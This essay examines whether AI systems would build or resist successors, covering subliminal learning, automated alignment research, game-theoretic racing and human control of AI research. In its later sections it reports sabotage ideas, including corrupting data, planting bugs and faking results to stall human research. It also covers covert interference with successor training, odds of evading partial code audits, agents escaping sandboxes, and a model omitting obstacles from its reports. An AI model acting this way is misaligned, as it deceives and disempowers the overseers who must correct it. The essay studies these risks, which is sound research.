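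Small changes in what an AI values can partly cancel out over generations. If each successor randomly cares 1% more or 1% less about paper clips than its maker did, the typical change after ten generations is about 3%. But if training always pushes in the same direction, for instance towards whatever is easiest to measure, the changes add up to about 10%.

### Traits that pass between models

Some experiments have suggested that a successor could pick up its maker's traits without anyone trying to pass them on. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief and colleagues, who investigated it further, describe the procedure:

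1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. They train a "student", another copy of the same model, on what is left.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes says that it loves cats.

This could help an AI pass on goals it can't describe, because the teacher's liking for cats reaches the student without appearing in the training data. But the transfer doesn't require the teacher to intend it. A builder that generated its successor's training data might pass on its faults in the same way, and checking the data for anything suspicious wouldn't reveal them.

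Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile, at least in the freely available models they tested. It depended on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's own weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. One of the models never showed it. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in several of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains models for customers, so it isn't clear whether the effect depended on LoRA there too.

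The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, the untrained model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in about 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Another student model was trained with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with that prompt and in about 1% with its usual one.

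An AI building a successor would want its goals to survive much more than a change of instructions. If the paper clip AI tested its successor under the same conditions it used for training, the successor might seem fully committed to making paper clips but lose that commitment in the factory. So far, the evidence from subliminal learning suggests that related models can share traits in surprising ways, but not that an AI could rely on this to pass on its goals.

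### AI systems that do alignment research

There is better evidence that AIs can do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AIs tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of a language model, including deception and flattery. They proposed the training methods and the data. They had to improve the model's scores on several safety tests while largely preserving its general ability.

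The AIs' best methods significantly reduced the bad behavior. They also worked on a test the AIs had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed for. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their methods did less well than the AIs' best ones. Giving the AIs human ideas to start from didn't help.

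The contest was somewhat uneven, because the people had only one attempt to produce a method, while the comparison used the AIs' strongest methods. The result is still impressive and supports the claim that an AI could make good use of many experiments. The finding about larger models is especially relevant to a builder that wants to test a method on a small successor before using it on a large one. But the figure of 4.7 compares the sizes of the models being trained with each other, so it doesn't show that an AI can align a system more capable than itself.

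Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about tasks where they don't know how to measure the faults. It warns that AIs doing alignment research could make systematic mistakes that nobody notices, and so give people false confidence that the next system is aligned, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

A critic of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cited an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand by judging whether it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to only look as if it was holding the ball, because this was easier and the judges couldn't tell the difference. The critic worried that AIs could similarly learn to produce arguments for alignment plans that only look sound. A programmer can check whether an AI changed the tests to make its code pass, but it is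 much harder to check whether a proposed change will make a future system more loyal.

Copies of an AI that check its successor may all make the same mistake. If three independent checks each miss a misaligned successor 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if three copies of the same AI carry out the checks and share a blind spot, all three may miss it in 100 cases out of 1,000. Running 10,000 copies of an AI can therefore make its research much faster, but might add very little to the reliability of its conclusions. Human researchers have shared blind spots too, but they at least have different brains and educations.

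Even complete success in this kind of research wouldn't show that an AI could pass on its own goals, because the automated researchers worked towards standards that people had written down and could measure. An AI that wanted its successor to bend metal would first have to discover that it wanted this, and no public test exists for that. If it found out, it could use many of the same training methods.

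Researchers could study this by training a model to have an unusual goal, without telling it what the goal is, and asking it to train a more capable model that shares its goals. They could then check whether the new model had the planted goal, a goal the first model mistakenly believed it had, or something else.

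## Whether the AI's own preference would decide the matter

An AI might prefer to have no successor and still help to make one, one reason being that somebody else may be about to build one. With the values used earlier (100 for an aligned successor, 0 for a misaligned one and 40 for carrying on alone), the paper clip AI builds only if the chance that its successor is aligned exceeds 0.4. Suppose it learns that the AI at a nearby steelworks is training a successor that will want the same metal. Carrying on alone is then worth only 10, and the threshold drops to 0.1. If the chance of alignment is 0.3, the paper clip AI will now build a successor it would previously have refused to build, even though it finds the idea no more appealing than before.

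A rival may lower the other values too. If the two successors would fight over the metal, even a loyal one might be worth only 25 to the paper clip AI. The threshold would then be 10/25, or 0.4 again. So "they will build it anyway" is a reason to join in only if a second builder still has enough to gain.

### When rivals would race

The earlier example of Conitzer's game set r, the expected damage to each player, at 1.5, against a benefit of 1 for whoever starts. The game changes a lot with the size of r. Let r be 0.75, and suppose that the damages add up if both players start. One player's results are then:

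| | The other starts | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Abstain | −0.75 | 0 |

Starting leaves a player 0.25 better off whatever the other does, so both start and each ends up with −0.5. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each would have got 0 if both had abstained. If r is only 0.25, both players also start, but each gets 0.5, which is better than if both had abstained. If r is 1.5, starting leaves a player 0.5 worse off whatever the other does, so starting is a mistake even if its rival starts.

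Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no danger. This would be true if such processes either always ended humanity or never did. With r at 1.5, each player then does best by copying the other, as in the earlier example. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the extremes, so the table below adds a middle case, in which a second process does half as much damage as the first. A dagger marks the cases he works out himself, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic.

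| Damage from one process (r) | Second process does equal damage | Second process does half the damage | Second process does no damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain † | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma † | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start and gain |
| 1.5 | Starting is a mistake † | Stag hunt | Stag hunt † |
| 2.5 | Starting is a mistake | Starting is a mistake | Stag hunt |

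The kind of agreement that could stop the players depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to abstain, so somebody has to enforce the promise. In a stag hunt, a player that believes the others will abstain has no reason to break its own promise, so a reliable way of checking on each other might be enough.

Conitzer prefers to illustrate the stag hunt with a house. Two tenants of a duplex both like candles, but the builder may have used extremely flammable materials, in which case a single candle would destroy the house. The risk is high enough that neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if the neighbor is lighting candles anyway, abstaining won't save the house. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this position, and suggests they could drift into it. The tenants used to light tiny candles, which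 were safe, and kept lighting candles when shops began to sell only huge ones. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pressing ahead with less ambitious methods, so each expects the others to press ahead with this one. He thinks they should be able to coordinate on stopping.

Conitzer's players are companies or countries, and his game needs some changes before it describes AIs. He assumes that a rival's process affects the other player only through the damage it does, which is reasonable for two companies that would both be content with a cure for cancer. But the paper clip AI loses its metal if the steelworks AI builds a perfectly loyal successor. Suppose this loss lowers its payoff by an extra 1, and the steelworks AI loses the same amount if the paper clip AI succeeds. Suppose also that r is 0.25 and damages add up. An AI that starts alone gets 0.75 and its rival gets −1.25. If both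 start, each gets −0.5. Starting is still better whatever the other does, so the AIs face a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk where both companies would gain. AIs whose goals conflict could therefore have more trouble holding back than the companies that made them.

### Whether AIs could agree to stop

Salib is more hopeful. He suspects that AI development may be a stag hunt rather than an arms race, and he gives several reasons why AIs might coordinate better than people:

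- They might show one another their code, and so reveal what they plan to do.
- An AI facing an exact copy of itself could work out the copy's plans from its own.
- There may be very few of them. Several dozen laboratories can make breakthroughs in machine learning, but the first AI able to improve itself will be alone.

The second advantage could solve even a prisoner's dilemma. If two copies are certain to make the same choice, either both start or neither does. With r at 0.75 and damages that add up, each copy gets −0.5 if both start and 0 if neither does, so it abstains. But this wouldn't help two AIs from different companies, and even copies may choose differently if their owners give them different instructions.

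AIs would also find it hard to reach an agreement by showing each other their code. A short program could abstain whenever its opponent's program was identical to its own, and both players could check this by reading. A modern AI's plans are somewhere in billions of weights, and Salib acknowledges in a footnote that the other AI would have to be able to understand the relevant parts. An AI that could do so might already have much of the ability it needs to align a successor, and would then need an agreement less.

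The small number of AIs may not last either. Salib expects people to keep making capable AIs after the first few have agreed to hold back, which could break the agreement or produce a superintelligence directly. He suggests the AIs might therefore try to stop people as well, by corrupting research teams' data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or leading them into dead ends with false results. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from themselves. It would also mean people had lost control of their own research to systems whose goals they didn't know.

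A forum post proposes a more open kind of alliance. People who want a pause could find allies among AIs that are otherwise their opponents, because even a misaligned AI has reason to fear a successor it can't align. The post predicts that a future version of Claude, Anthropic's model, will try to stop its successor from being trained by using persuasion or trickery, at least occasionally or in artificial tests.

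The author would like AIs to raise such objections early and honestly, while people still have more power than AIs do. One way to encourage this might be to fill training data with the idea that a model may politely ask its creators to stop, though the author says nobody should do this without wide agreement.

The alliance would probably be temporary. A misaligned AI would support a pause only until it could align a successor with itself, and it would spend the pause working on that, as the fictional Sable does. It would also want people to stop retraining it, while people would want the pause partly so that they could retrain it. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep its job would give the same warnings as a well-meaning one. Its developers could ask whether it would also support a pause in which they switched it off. A well-meaning AI might agree, but so might a misaligned one that understood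 why they were asking.

### Who decides at present

The simplest objection comes from a commenter on another forum thread, who says that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. So far, people do seem to be making the decisions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research AI does, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from the AI's own ideas.

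Most of the available figures on how much code AI writes come from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a claim Anthropic made in mid-2026, and The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. But writing code is different from deciding what to build. Anthropic described three possible futures and, The Decoder reports, placed itself in the one where AI makes research far more efficient but people keep control of the direction of that research. In another, AI improves itself without people.

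METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has since spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant, and that it found "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

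METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimate is less solid than it may appear. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

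Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is skeptical of the idea and notes that these claims appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The sale gave Anthropic a reason to want people to believe its AI is speeding up its research. But the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

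Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Even if they were right, research as a whole could speed up much less. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because the slow part is now human review of the code Claude writes.

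Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

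OpenAI, which has set itself a more explicit goal, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. On November 17 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety document for two new models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The smaller model, Sol, does not. These are OpenAI's own ratings of what its models can do, and meeting the threshold doesn't mean that Astra chooses to improve anything.

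Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, before using Astra more widely inside the company. Humans also decided to pause training in 2026. OpenAI delayed training runs after its agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and it paused more training in September after an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*. Nobody has reported that either pause happened because an AI objected to having a successor.

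The companies seem to be looking for a way out of Conitzer's game. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism, verifiable by all, to slow or pause frontier development, which is what players in a stag hunt would need. When Anthropic's chief executive later called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. At about the same time, METR found that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed.

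### How a preference could still matter

An AI without authority over a project can still influence it, especially if it does much of the work. Suppose the paper clip AI's owners tell it to help train a successor that will want steel. It could refuse openly, argue against the project, work badly on purpose, or secretly alter the training data so that the successor wants paper clips instead.

Whether an AI could get away with sabotage depends on how much of its work people check. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes a week to a company's research code, and people examine a random 500 of them closely enough to notice any sabotage. Each harmful change then has a 5% chance of being caught. If the plan needs 20 harmful changes, the chance that people find at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Partial checking therefore defends fairly well against sabotage that needs many changes, but poorly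 against a single well-chosen change. Outsiders could also exploit partial checking. Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone who compromised an AI research agent inside a laboratory could subtly influence the systems it develops.

People may also formally have the final say but defer to the AI. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy, told Cybernews that engineers could become "rubber stamps" if they can't check in time what AI agents have done. Conitzer compares people in this position to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after software has labeled the person high-risk. Judges may already be reluctant to overrule fairly simple software in a situation they know well. Conitzer expects people to find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing that an even more capable one is safe.

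In that situation, the AI's preference might decide the matter after all. If people approve whatever the AI recommends, an AI that wants a successor can recommend one, and an AI that fears a successor can keep finding reasons for delay. Delay would at least give people longer to notice what was happening.

### The predicted plateau

AI progress has so far shown no sign of the plateau that Salib predicted at about the level of an average person. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Unreleased models are important to the result because someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump.

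But Salib added the proviso that the AIs must have some say, and they don't seem to have much. People choose the projects, supply the computers and tell the models what to do, so fast progress under these conditions doesn't refute him. What is happening is closer to his warning that people might push AI past human level themselves. (One could also question whether today's systems match an average person at every cognitive task, as his prediction requires.)

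The proviso makes the prediction easier to defend but less reassuring. A plateau that arrives only if AIs have a say is no reassurance about the period in which companies decide, and people have to get through that period first.

The evidence counts somewhat more against a stronger version of the idea, in which any AI that understands the danger will try to stop its successor. GPT-4 could already explain that danger, and far more capable models now help to build their replacements, apparently in large numbers and without much trouble. Widespread secret resistance would be hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace of progress, though progress might have been even faster without it. More likely, these models mostly do the tasks they are given and have no goal that a successor would threaten.

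This could change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. As AIs direct more of the research, the situation will come closer to the one Salib had in mind and become a better test of his prediction.

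### What developers ask of models that build models

Developers don't want an AI's view of its successor to be decisive. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and plays a central part in its training, puts being "broadly safe" above everything else, including ethics. Being safe here mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives safety this priority because training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

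This rule would forbid a model that helps train its successor from doing most of what Salib imagines AIs doing to hold up human research. Claude wouldn't be allowed to delay the successor by secretly adding bugs to its code, even if it was confident that the successor would be dangerous. It also wouldn't be allowed to prevent people from stopping a training run that it wanted to continue. But Anthropic says it isn't asking for blind obedience, even to itself, so the rule seems to allow an open objection, much like the honest request to stop that the forum post hoped for.

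In terms of the break-even rule, Anthropic is trying to give Claude a goal that outweighs any interest in what the next model will value. A Claude that fully adopted this goal might have an opinion about its successor and still leave the decision to the people responsible. It would then face the problem that Demski and Garrabrant raised about cautious AIs, because a system that defers to people has no special reason to build another that does. The people directing the work would have to ask for a successor that defers to people and check that they had got one.

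Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Much of the acceleration that METR studied came from unreleased models working inside the company, and the constitution may not govern them. Anthropic also acknowledges that describing how it wants its models to behave isn't evidence that they behave that way.

There is very little published evidence on how models treat their successors. Hao and Ho's multiple-choice stories are the most direct test so far, and they involved no real training. The self-improvement evaluations in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 measure whether a model can improve AI systems, and a model could do well on them while preferring that nobody used the results.

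A better experiment would give a model real training work. Researchers could ask it to train 100 successors that share its apparent preferences and 100 that conflict with them, make the two tasks equally difficult, and leave it opportunities to interfere that it might think were unmonitored. If the second group came out worse, or closer to the model's preferences than the instructions allowed, the model's own preference would be affecting its work. If the model did both tasks equally well, the result would be encouraging but hard to interpret if the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.
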